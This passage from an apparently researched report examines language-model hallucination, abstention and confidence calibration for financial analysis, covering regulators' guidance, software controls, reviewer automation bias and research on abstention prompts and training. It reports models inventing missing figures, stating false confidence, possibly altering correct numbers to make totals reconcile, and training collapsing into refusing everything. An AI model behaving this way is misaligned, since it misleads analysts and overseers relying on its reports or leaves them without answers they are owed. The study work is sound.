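The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, because it deals mainly with generative AI and agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what examiners may look for. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what the system can do, which data it can reach and when a person has to review its work. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Tracking rare events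 matters because a model that performs well on average can still fabricate a figure that decides a loan. But the framework creates no enforceable standards, and its suggestions to banks mostly use "may" or "could".

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. A bank may therefore face detailed questions about its AI even though no rule specifies what the answers should be.

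Brokerage firms, by contrast, must follow rules that apply whatever technology they use. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, explained how those rules apply in *GenAI*, part of its December 2025 oversight report. Rule 3110, for example, requires a firm to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. A firm that relies on generative AI within that system may need to consider whether the model is reliable and accurate.

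According to FINRA, its member firms use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them, tasks in which a missing page can lead to an invented figure. FINRA suggests testing for accuracy and reliability, logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and having people review outputs. It adds that an agent's results can be hard to trace when they depend on a long chain of steps. These are suggestions, though a firm that ignored them might struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable. Almazora (2026) reported in December, in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, that FINRA's next annual report covers AI agents again.

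### Rules elsewhere

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and their providers to declare that level and the metrics used. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

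*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles. The credit category concerns individuals, so it includes a tool that scores a person's creditworthiness but generally not one that calculates a company's operating margin for an equity analyst.

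In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to set regulatory capital. It sets expectations rather than legal rules. Its definition of a model allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so a language model can fall within it, whereas the US definition requires "quantitative estimates". In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management under which all financial institutions should keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate each by its potential impact and apply controls to match. The guidelines explicitly include generative AI and agents. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but the authority can take a firm's compliance into account when it assesses the firm's risk.

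The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "confabulation" for what most researchers call hallucination. Its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide from 2024, defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. By this definition, an invented margin of "14.2%" is clearly a confabulation, while "probably around 14%" is debatable. NIST suggests comparing outputs with known correct data and verifying the sources they cite.

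None of these binding rules explicitly requires a firm to measure abstention or calibration. Article 15 comes closest, because a provider could declare selective accuracy and coverage as its metrics, but it could instead declare plain accuracy, which rewards guessing. A firm could therefore meet its legal duties without finding out what its model does when a page is missing.

### How the controls work

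Most controls that supervisors mention are general, so a firm has to turn them into specific checks. The table gives examples for a tool that extracts figures from company filings.

| Control | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A source location for every figure | Operating income that appears nowhere in the filing | Last year's operating income, copied from the wrong column |
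| Arithmetic done in code | A slip in dividing $119 million by $840 million | A gross margin under the heading "operating margin" |
| Empty fields kept empty | A missing cost that a spreadsheet treats as zero | A missing cost that the model replaces with a guess |
| Reconciliation against totals | Operating expenses of $271 million instead of $217 million | A whole table read in thousands instead of millions |
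| Low-confidence cases sent to a person | A figure that changes each time the model reads a blurred scan | An outdated figure that the model gives every time |
| Logs | The same mistake in other reports, once someone finds it in one | A mistake that nobody has found |
| A named owner | A known fault that each team expects another to fix | A fault that nobody reports to the owner |
| Retesting after a change | A new model version that fills in fields the old one left empty | A fault that appears only in a type of filing missing from the test |

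A source location helps only if software checks it, because the model could invent the location as easily as the figure. The model returns a page and a table cell with each figure, and the software opens that cell and compares the two numbers. Comparing the row and column headings as well would catch many wrong-column errors, though the check might treat "operating income" and "adjusted operating income" as a match. A calculated figure has no source location, so the model must return the formula and a location for each input.

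When code does the arithmetic, the model chooses the inputs and the program calculates the result. The remaining risk is that the model chooses the wrong formula. For standard ratios, a firm can remove most of that risk by writing the formulas itself.

Some output templates require a number in every field, which leaves the model no way to abstain. A better template also accepts "not found", with a reason, and every later step has to preserve that entry. Take the filing with revenue of $840 million, cost of sales of $504 million and no figure for operating expenses. Even if the model correctly abstains, a spreadsheet that treats the missing figure as zero will report a false operating income of $336 million and a margin of 40%. If the formulas instead return "not found" whenever an input is missing, the analyst can see that the figure is missing.

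Reconciliation requires the filing to give the same information in two ways. If it states operating income of $119 million, the software can subtract cost of sales and operating expenses from revenue and compare the result with that figure. Errors that cancel out will pass. For example, cost of sales of $514 million and operating expenses of $207 million also leave $119 million, but the gross margin becomes 38.8% instead of 40%. The software should send any mismatch to a person, because a model asked to make the figures add up may do so by changing a correct one.

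Sending low-confidence cases to a person relies on the scores and thresholds described in the previous section, so it can miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. It also requires enough reviewers to check every case below the threshold properly, or the review becomes a formality.

The other controls in the table act on the process instead of individual figures. Suppose an analyst notices that the tool has read a loss in brackets as a profit. With good logs, the firm can find every report in which the same model version read a bracketed figure. A named owner decides whether to suspend the tool in the meantime, so that person needs the authority to do it. The fix may be a new prompt, which could cause faults of its own, so the firm reruns a fixed set of test filings before the tool goes back into use. That set should include filings with missing pages, because a change that improves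 accuracy may also make the model guess more. (A later section covers how large such a test should be.)

### Withholding errors and correcting them

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six layers of checks added to a system that extracts records with a language model. In this benchmark, voting between answers and asking the model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Checks with fixed rules did better than paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited how many usable records the system produced.

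Those layers therefore raised selective accuracy by lowering coverage. Someone still has to find the right figure for every record the system withholds, so a firm that counts only the errors it stopped will underestimate the remaining work. InfoQ recommends looking up values directly wherever possible instead of generating them. Many filings now include machine-readable data, so a program can read revenue from that data without guessing.

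### The reply from those who test models

People who favour testing the model itself can point out that several of these controls depend on how the model behaves. A field stays empty only if the model leaves it empty. Suppose the filing states neither operating expenses nor operating income, and the model confidently supplies operating expenses of $210 million. The confidence score is high, so no reviewer sees the case. The code correctly calculates a margin of 15% from the invented figure, and reconciliation can't catch the error because the filing states no total to compare it with. Of the checks on individual figures, only the source location can catch it, and a firm without that check will publish the 15%. A test with deleted inputs would have shown that the model invents missing figures before anyone used the tool.

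Checking also takes time. If a tool extracts 1,000 figures a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, full review takes 33 hours of work a day. The firm might then drop the tool, or keep it and let the reviews get shorter. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the EU forum Futurium, predicts shorter reviews. Its example is a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift, which would allow 29 seconds for each if the shift lasted eight hours. The post goes too far in calling human review "structurally impossible", since a firm can review fewer cases properly, but its arithmetic applies to any firm that promises a human check on everything.

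### How well people catch errors

*Checking, checking* (Sandle, 2026) draws on a survey to warn organisations against treating human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard. A survey can't show how many errors reviewers miss, because the reviewers don't know about those errors. Counting missed errors requires experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are.

*Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* describes an experiment that Raymond Panko ran in 1999. Students searched a spreadsheet for errors that Panko had planted. They found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% in groups of three. If three people missed errors independently, they would find 1 − 0.37³, or 95%, between them. Some errors were probably hard for everyone to see, so adding reviewers helps less than it would if they missed errors independently.

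Panko's 63% detection rate gives a rough idea of what selective review can achieve. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 daily figures are wrong, and the 200 with the lowest confidence include 24 of those errors. A reviewer who checks only those 200 and catches errors at Panko's rate will remove 15, leaving 25. Checking all 1,000 would take five times the work and still leave 15, more than a third of the errors.

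Panko's students had no machine suggesting that the figures were right, and such a suggestion can make reviewers much worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but even the experts often followed wrong suggestions about images they could examine themselves.

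*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment with management consultants that came closer to financial analysis. The consultants had to recommend a strategy using a spreadsheet of financial data and interview notes, and the task was designed so that GPT-4 would tend to give a plausible but wrong answer. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. The consultants were using the model to solve a problem rather than checking its finished work, and GPT-4 is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people have not necessarily become better at spotting the ones that remain.

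Reviewers may even become less alert when a model makes fewer mistakes. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If reviewers of financial figures behaved the same way, cutting a model's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the errors that got past them from 16 to 3 per 1,000 figures. That improvement would still be well worth having, but it would be only about fivefold, even though the model made a tenth as many errors.

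These results support giving software every check it can do, because fatigue and deference to the model don't affect a program that compares a figure with its source. People can then concentrate on questions that need judgement, such as whether adjusted operating income is the right measure for a particular valuation. When a person has to check a figure, they can read it in the filing before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer, but it avoids showing them a suggested answer first, which is what misled the radiologists in Dratsch's study.

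A firm can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the figures they check, as long as it removes any they miss before releasing the figures. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, and the firm can use that rate to decide how many errors it can accept from the model. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which may help keep reviewers alert. The planted errors should include plausible invented figures as well as typing mistakes, because a reviewer who spots a misplaced decimal point may still approve a 15% margin from a filing that didn't include operating expenses.

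## Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

A bank can include a penalty for errors in its assistant's instructions, but this protects analysts only if the model abstains more often as the penalty rises. Otherwise, the model will make the same guesses whether the prompt sets the threshold t at 50% or 90%.

To follow a threshold t, a model must have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with t. Telling a model that it may say "I don't know" meets only the first requirement. This can raise abstention without making the model respond to t, so a high abstention rate does not show that the model is following the threshold. Moon makes this argument and tests the requirements separately.

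### What moves abstention in small open models

The main tests in Moon's November 2026 paper cover 12 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They come from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon also ran exploratory tests on eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects.

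The prompt included Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained.

| | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints (average) | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
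| 12 checkpoints, with the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 53% | 54% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with the line | 53% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, with the line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At t = 75%, the extra line raised the checkpoints' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold t from 50% to 90% lowered the average by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Rates above 90% have little room to rise, but four of the exploratory models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and a higher t raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

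A model that follows the stated threshold should also be consistent. If it declines a question at a threshold of 50%, its estimated chance of being right is below 50%, so it should also decline that question at 90%. Without the line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. Moon acknowledges that some of these reversals could be noise, or that stating a threshold might change a model's estimate.

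With the line, the reversals nearly disappeared. The flat rates could then reflect low confidence, because a model that gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at all three thresholds. That confidence would be too low, however. When Moon applied a 50% threshold to recalibrated P(True), answers to 46% of the questions passed, and 71% of those answers were right.

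To test only whether models compare the probability of being correct with t, Moon gave them the probability. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated chance that the answer was correct, and the rule. The model then had to give the answer or abstain. If the stated chance was 70%, for example, a model following the rule would answer at t = 50% and abstain at t = 90%. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means switching exactly where the rule requires.

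That scale is strict, since a model that switches gradually around the right thresholds might score only 0.22. The test does not fully isolate the comparison for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because their decisions depended about as much on their own P(True) as on the supplied probability. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned a quiz question without showing one. Two exploratory models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher with supplied probabilities, at 0.46 and 0.31. Yet with the "I abstain" line, raising t from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

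Moon's external threshold responded to t because software made the comparison. With calibration labels from the same questions, it accepted answers to 46% of them at t = 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, while the models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at every threshold. On the rule's scale, where a model that never answers scores t, the external threshold scored 0.067 higher than the "I abstain" line at t = 50%, with no clear difference at 75% and an advantage of only 0.006 at 90%.

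The external threshold did worse when it was calibrated on one dataset and applied to another. After calibration on TriviaQA, it accepted answers to 29% of PopQA questions at t = 75% and scored lower than never answering. A score that corresponded to 75% accuracy on TriviaQA probably corresponded to lower accuracy on PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold rejected too many answers but still beat the line at t = 50%.

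### Larger models

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as t rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored lower than they would have by never answering. Moon gave the same rule to the released versions of the four small models, using questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. These models also scored lower than they would have by never answering, but none abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%.

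*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions. The prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, with refusals scoring 0. At a penalty of 8 (t = 89%), stating the points barely helped. On graduate-level science questions, it raised the average score per question from −3.66 to −3.47, although refusing everything would have scored 0. In the most extreme setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the science questions.

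The models could weigh the stakes when the task required nothing else. When the prompt offered the same payoffs for a blind choice among four boxes, they refused to choose 93% to 99% of the time. Wu and colleagues then split the original task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and decided whether to submit the answer. At a penalty of 8, splitting the task raised the average science score to −1.31 and GPT-4o's score from −3.21 to −0.05. The scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved but stayed below zero. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not reliably help.

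The last of the three calls only has to compare the model's confidence with a threshold. A program could do this without error, which would turn the method into an external threshold on stated confidence. When the penalty for errors was low, using separate calls lowered scores because the models still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in that case.

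In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less response to stated penalties. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100, which makes t 99%. The models rarely abstained at any penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. The models also stated their confidence, but at penalties of 10 or more, their decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with that confidence and the penalty on only 12% to 62% of these questions.

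Wang and colleagues then stopped letting the models decide when to abstain and instead applied a threshold to their stated confidence. At these penalties, a wrong answer scores almost −1. The threshold raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score from −0.52 to −0.17 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost zero. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for never answering. Their stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with a calibration error of 84 percentage points.

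The prompt may explain part of this result. Right after the scoring rule, it included the instruction "provide your best answer", which invites an answer to every question. A second version added an instruction to abstain if the model was not confident enough, but it kept the request for a best answer, and the results changed little.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, got a much clearer response from a prompt that explicitly told models to compare their confidence with a threshold. They tested GPT-4o and three open models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four answer options. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence without writing it down, answer if it was above the stated threshold, and otherwise choose option 5, which meant asking another model for advice.

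GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose. The researchers first measured its confidence from token probabilities. In their statistical model of its decisions, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% more than tripled the odds of abstaining at any given level of confidence. However, GPT-4o was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right.

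Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects whether a model abstains. They altered the internal activations of the open model Gemma 3 27B to raise or lower its confidence, and its abstention rate ranged from 7% to 66.5%. This is good evidence that changing the activations can change the decision to abstain, but weaker evidence that the decision depends on confidence in the answer, because the researchers derived the alterations partly from the probability the model assigned to abstaining.

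Paying a model to abstain may work better than penalising its errors. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, varied both. If a right answer earns 1, an error costs L and an abstention earns g, answering pays when p − (1 − p)L > g, so

t = (L + g) / (1 + L).

The paper's standard prompt set L to 1 and g to 0.4, which makes t 70%. It also asked for the model's confidence and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of PopQA questions, compared with 97% without these instructions. The share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

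Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention to see whether the model would have answered correctly. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have raised t, the confidence threshold for answering, from 70% to 99%. But the share of would-be wrong answers that GPT-5 mini withheld barely changed, going from 48% to 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. Even then, the model was not following the payoffs, because it still gave two-thirds of the answers it would have got right, although abstaining would have earned 40 times as much.

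This seems to conflict with Moon's results, because t is the reward for abstaining in Kalai and colleagues' rule, and raising t had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the size of the reward matters less than whether the prompt rewards abstention at all.

### How much size and wording explain

Size probably explains part of the difference between studies. The fairest comparison is between Moon's small models and Kalai and colleagues' frontier models, because both groups received the same rule. Only the frontier models abstained more as t rose, but developers also train frontier models differently from small open ones. And size alone is not enough. Results for Moon's two 32-billion-parameter models changed by less than a point with the "I abstain" line, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both newer than GPT-4o, hardly responded to Wang and colleagues' penalties.

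The wording of the prompt matters at least as much as the penalty for errors. At t = 75%, Moon's checkpoints abstained on 9% of questions when the prompt also asked for a short reply and on 24% when it stated the rule as point penalties. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and told them to say "I don't know" if they did not know. Zong and colleagues found that, when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%.

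Gemma 3 27B shows how much a prompt's wording can change a model's results. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. Its later results therefore come from a prompt selected for high abstention, and a firm's first prompt may not work as well.

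These results suggest that larger models can respond to a threshold when the prompt makes abstention an ordinary option and explains how to decide. But they respond too weakly or inconsistently for a user to rely on the threshold. None of these studies tested the models that led AA-Omniscience in late 2026, which may do better.

Open rubrics, which state the penalty for errors, are still a fair way to score models, and a model that ignores the penalty should lose points. But a stated penalty is a poor way for a firm to control its own model unless the firm has checked that the model responds to it. A bank could check by asking its assistant the same 200 questions at t = 50% and t = 90%. Suppose the assistant declines 60 questions at 50% and 64 at 90%, but at 90% it answers 15 of the questions it declined at 50%. The threshold is then not determining its decisions, even though it declined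 slightly more questions overall.

### Training models to abstain

Developers could label Abstain-R1's unanswerable questions in advance, but not the facts that a particular model doesn't know. R-Tuning, an early method, identifies these by asking the model each training question first, then teaches it to decline the ones it doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that the resulting labels fit only that version of the model.

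Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL, for example, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The net score uses the same values, so TruthRL trains the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 50%.

In practice, such training can make a model abstain far too often. These methods usually compare several replies to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Early in training, when many answers are wrong, abstentions tend to score above that average. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all score 0, and training no longer pushes the model to answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Che and colleagues that traces the collapse into constant abstention to this lack of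 a training signal. Che and colleagues also found that the usual safeguard, a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, stops working.

Changing the rewards does not easily control how often a model answers. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with TruthRL using different rewards for abstaining, coverage barely changed. Moon reports that when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adapt to a penalty stated in the prompt (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025), it responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better and beat an external threshold at high penalties. A bank with one standard for drafts and another for published valuations could maintain two models, but it would need to train another for each new standard.

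### Better answers or better abstention?

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked what abstention training improves. They compared TruthRL with an external threshold on the same starting models, adjusting the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions. With that share fixed, one method can make fewer errors than the other only by giving better answers or by better choosing which answers to withhold.

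For example, suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. After training, it answers 80. If 15 of the 20 withheld answers would have been wrong and training also corrects 5 errors overall, 40 − 15 − 5 = 20 wrong answers remain, or 25% of those given. An external threshold can withhold the same 15 wrong answers, but it cannot correct the other 5.

Across three open models and three sets of factual questions, about 84% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong. The figure was about 85% for an external threshold using semantic entropy and 59% for one using token probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage over the semantic entropy threshold came entirely from better answers.

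Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy, then used a probe of their internal activations to decide which answers to release. At equal coverage, the method's error rate was 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. The margin is narrow, but the user can also change the threshold without retraining. However, the training rewards guessing because it scores every reply except a right answer at −1, so a firm that used such a model without the probe would probably get more invented answers than before. The firm would also need to refit the probe after training, because accuracy training often weakens the model's own confidence signals.

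### Learning to abstain from one example

*AbstentionOPSD*, a November 2026 paper, shows that training on a single example can raise abstention. The example asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. A frozen copy of the model was told to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. The model being trained did not see this instruction. It wrote 32 replies at each step, and training moved its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

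After ten training steps, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%, in tests covering maths, history and science. Giving the original model the instruction without training raised the rate to 75%. Training slightly reduced accuracy on answerable questions, from 91% to 87%. Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount, but the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose only from 54% to 64%.

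Abstention did not improve when the researchers restored the initial rate and trained on the complete problem, so the missing information mattered. The choice of problem also mattered, since two other unanswerable problems produced almost no gain. The researchers propose choosing an example by how much the frozen copy's predictions differ from the untrained model's. However, the payphone problem ranked 541st of 599 on that measure and still produced a better model than the two highest-ranked problems, so the measure does not reliably identify the best example.

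This result is encouraging for a bank worried about missing pages. But it concerns questions that lack information, and the training doesn't let the user choose how cautious the model should be when it might simply be wrong.

### Training models to follow a threshold

Moon tested whether OLMo 3 could learn to abstain more as a stated confidence threshold rose. Each training example stated a threshold of 50% or 90%. The correct reply was an answer if the model's recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. After training, OLMo 3 answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 31% at 50%, and 1% at 75%. If it had learned the rule, it would have answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, even at thresholds absent from training, such as 30% and 75%.

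Training on four thresholds worked better. The model then answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, with almost no inconsistent decisions. At thresholds of 40% and 60%, which it had not seen in training, it scored higher than it would have by never answering, but at 75% it did not. This version also had 50% more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored higher than never answering at 75% after training on only two thresholds, though Moon ran that test once, on 500 questions.

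A small change in wording undid OLMo 3's training. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions at t = 75% to more than 90%, and the version trained on four thresholds answered 93%. Analysts often ask for short replies, so a firm that trains a model to abstain should test it with requests written the way its staff would write them.

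## Do expressed doubts match the model's uncertainty, and do readers use them?

Withholding doubtful answers also discards correct ones. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), confidence scores usually separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% can mean discarding more than half of its right answers. The alternative is to let the model answer and say how sure it is.

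An analyst would then get "the margin was probably around 14%" instead of nothing. This helps only if "probably" appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong and the analyst treats those answers differently. A model can meet one condition without the other, so evaluators need to test them separately.

### Measuring whether the wording fits

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the usual measure, called faithfulness. A grading model rates the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1, as the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, judging only from its wording. The tested model's confidence in the claim is the share of 20 new answers to the same question that do not contradict it. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

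Suppose a model replies, "Revenue was $840 million, and net income was probably $62 million." The grader rates the revenue claim 1.0 and the net income claim 0.7. All 20 new answers agree on revenue, but 10 of them give a different net income, so the model's confidence is 1.0 for revenue and 0.5 for net income. The gaps between rating and confidence are 0 and 0.2, and faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.90. Without the "probably", the second gap would be 0.5 and faithfulness would fall to 0.75.

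Unnecessary doubt also lowers the score. If all 20 answers had given $62 million, "probably" would have left a gap of 0.3. Because the score measures faithfulness rather than accuracy, stating $62 million flatly would earn a perfect score even if the figure were outdated, as long as the model repeated it every time. The average can also hide a serious problem, since a report with 49 figures worded to match the model's confidence and one stated as fact despite 50% confidence would score 0.99.

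Yona and colleagues compare models by grouping the answers into ten confidence bands and giving each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, no matter how easy the questions are.

### How well models do

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions. They scored how well the doubt each model expressed matched its confidence, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. With an ordinary prompt, the models expressed no doubt and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on obscure questions, but it scored only 0.59 on questions from real users. Even with this instruction, models often hedged answers they were confident in and gave uncertain answers without hedging.

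In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. In their method, another model writes instructions that encourage the model being tested to reflect on its confidence. This improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time.

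A model can raise these scores without learning when to hedge. By the formula, a model that attached the same fifty-fifty hedge to every answer would score 0.75, higher than any of the averages above, and one that always sounded 90% sure would score about 0.59. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 may therefore reflect slightly more caution on every answer. Both papers found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which supports this interpretation. Evaluators should report that correlation alongside the faithfulness score.

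A notice under every reply that "AI can make mistakes" is the extreme case of an uninformative warning. It is true, but it is the same under right and wrong answers, so it can't help an analyst decide which figure to check.

The choice of grader also matters. In *MetaFaith*, the final grader's ratings of short hedged answers correlated at 0.67 with human ratings. In the same check, ratings from the grading set-up in Yona and colleagues' 2024 paper correlated at only 0.21, although their own check had found general agreement with human ratings.

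### Whether models have a code of their own

A model might use "perhaps" whenever it is 90% sure. That would mislead a new reader, but a bank using the model could learn that "perhaps" means 90%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, use hedges this consistently. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences containing it, then checked whether that average held for other questions.

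For GPT-5, the average was off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and by 26 points on other datasets. A translation table built from questions about annual reports might therefore fail on questions about loan agreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were more consistent, at 8 and 12 points, but its hedges were nearly interchangeable because the average confidence behind them typically varied by only 8% of its mean.

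Most models' expressions kept a fairly consistent order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses. *MetaFaith*-style instructions made the hedges less distinct in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried them on.

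Another option is to adjust the wording after the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes software that measures confidence and rewrites the answer to match, which worked better than prompting. The result depends on the accuracy of the confidence score, and the most robust score required repeated sampling. A firm that did this could also publish a fixed vocabulary that gives a probability range for each phrase. For example, Kumaran and colleagues defined "likely" as 60% to 70% and "highly likely" as 80% to 90% in one of their prompts.

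### Stated percentages

When models state their confidence as a percentage instead of in vague words, they use very few different numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on about 3,100 questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those. Asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead made every model's confidence a slightly better guide to which answers were right.

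Some newer models are still overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. On answers where it stated at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time, though its accuracy fell to 88.9% in a version of the test with buried evidence. The exact gaps are uncertain because a provisional review of the grading reduced the number of wrong answers.

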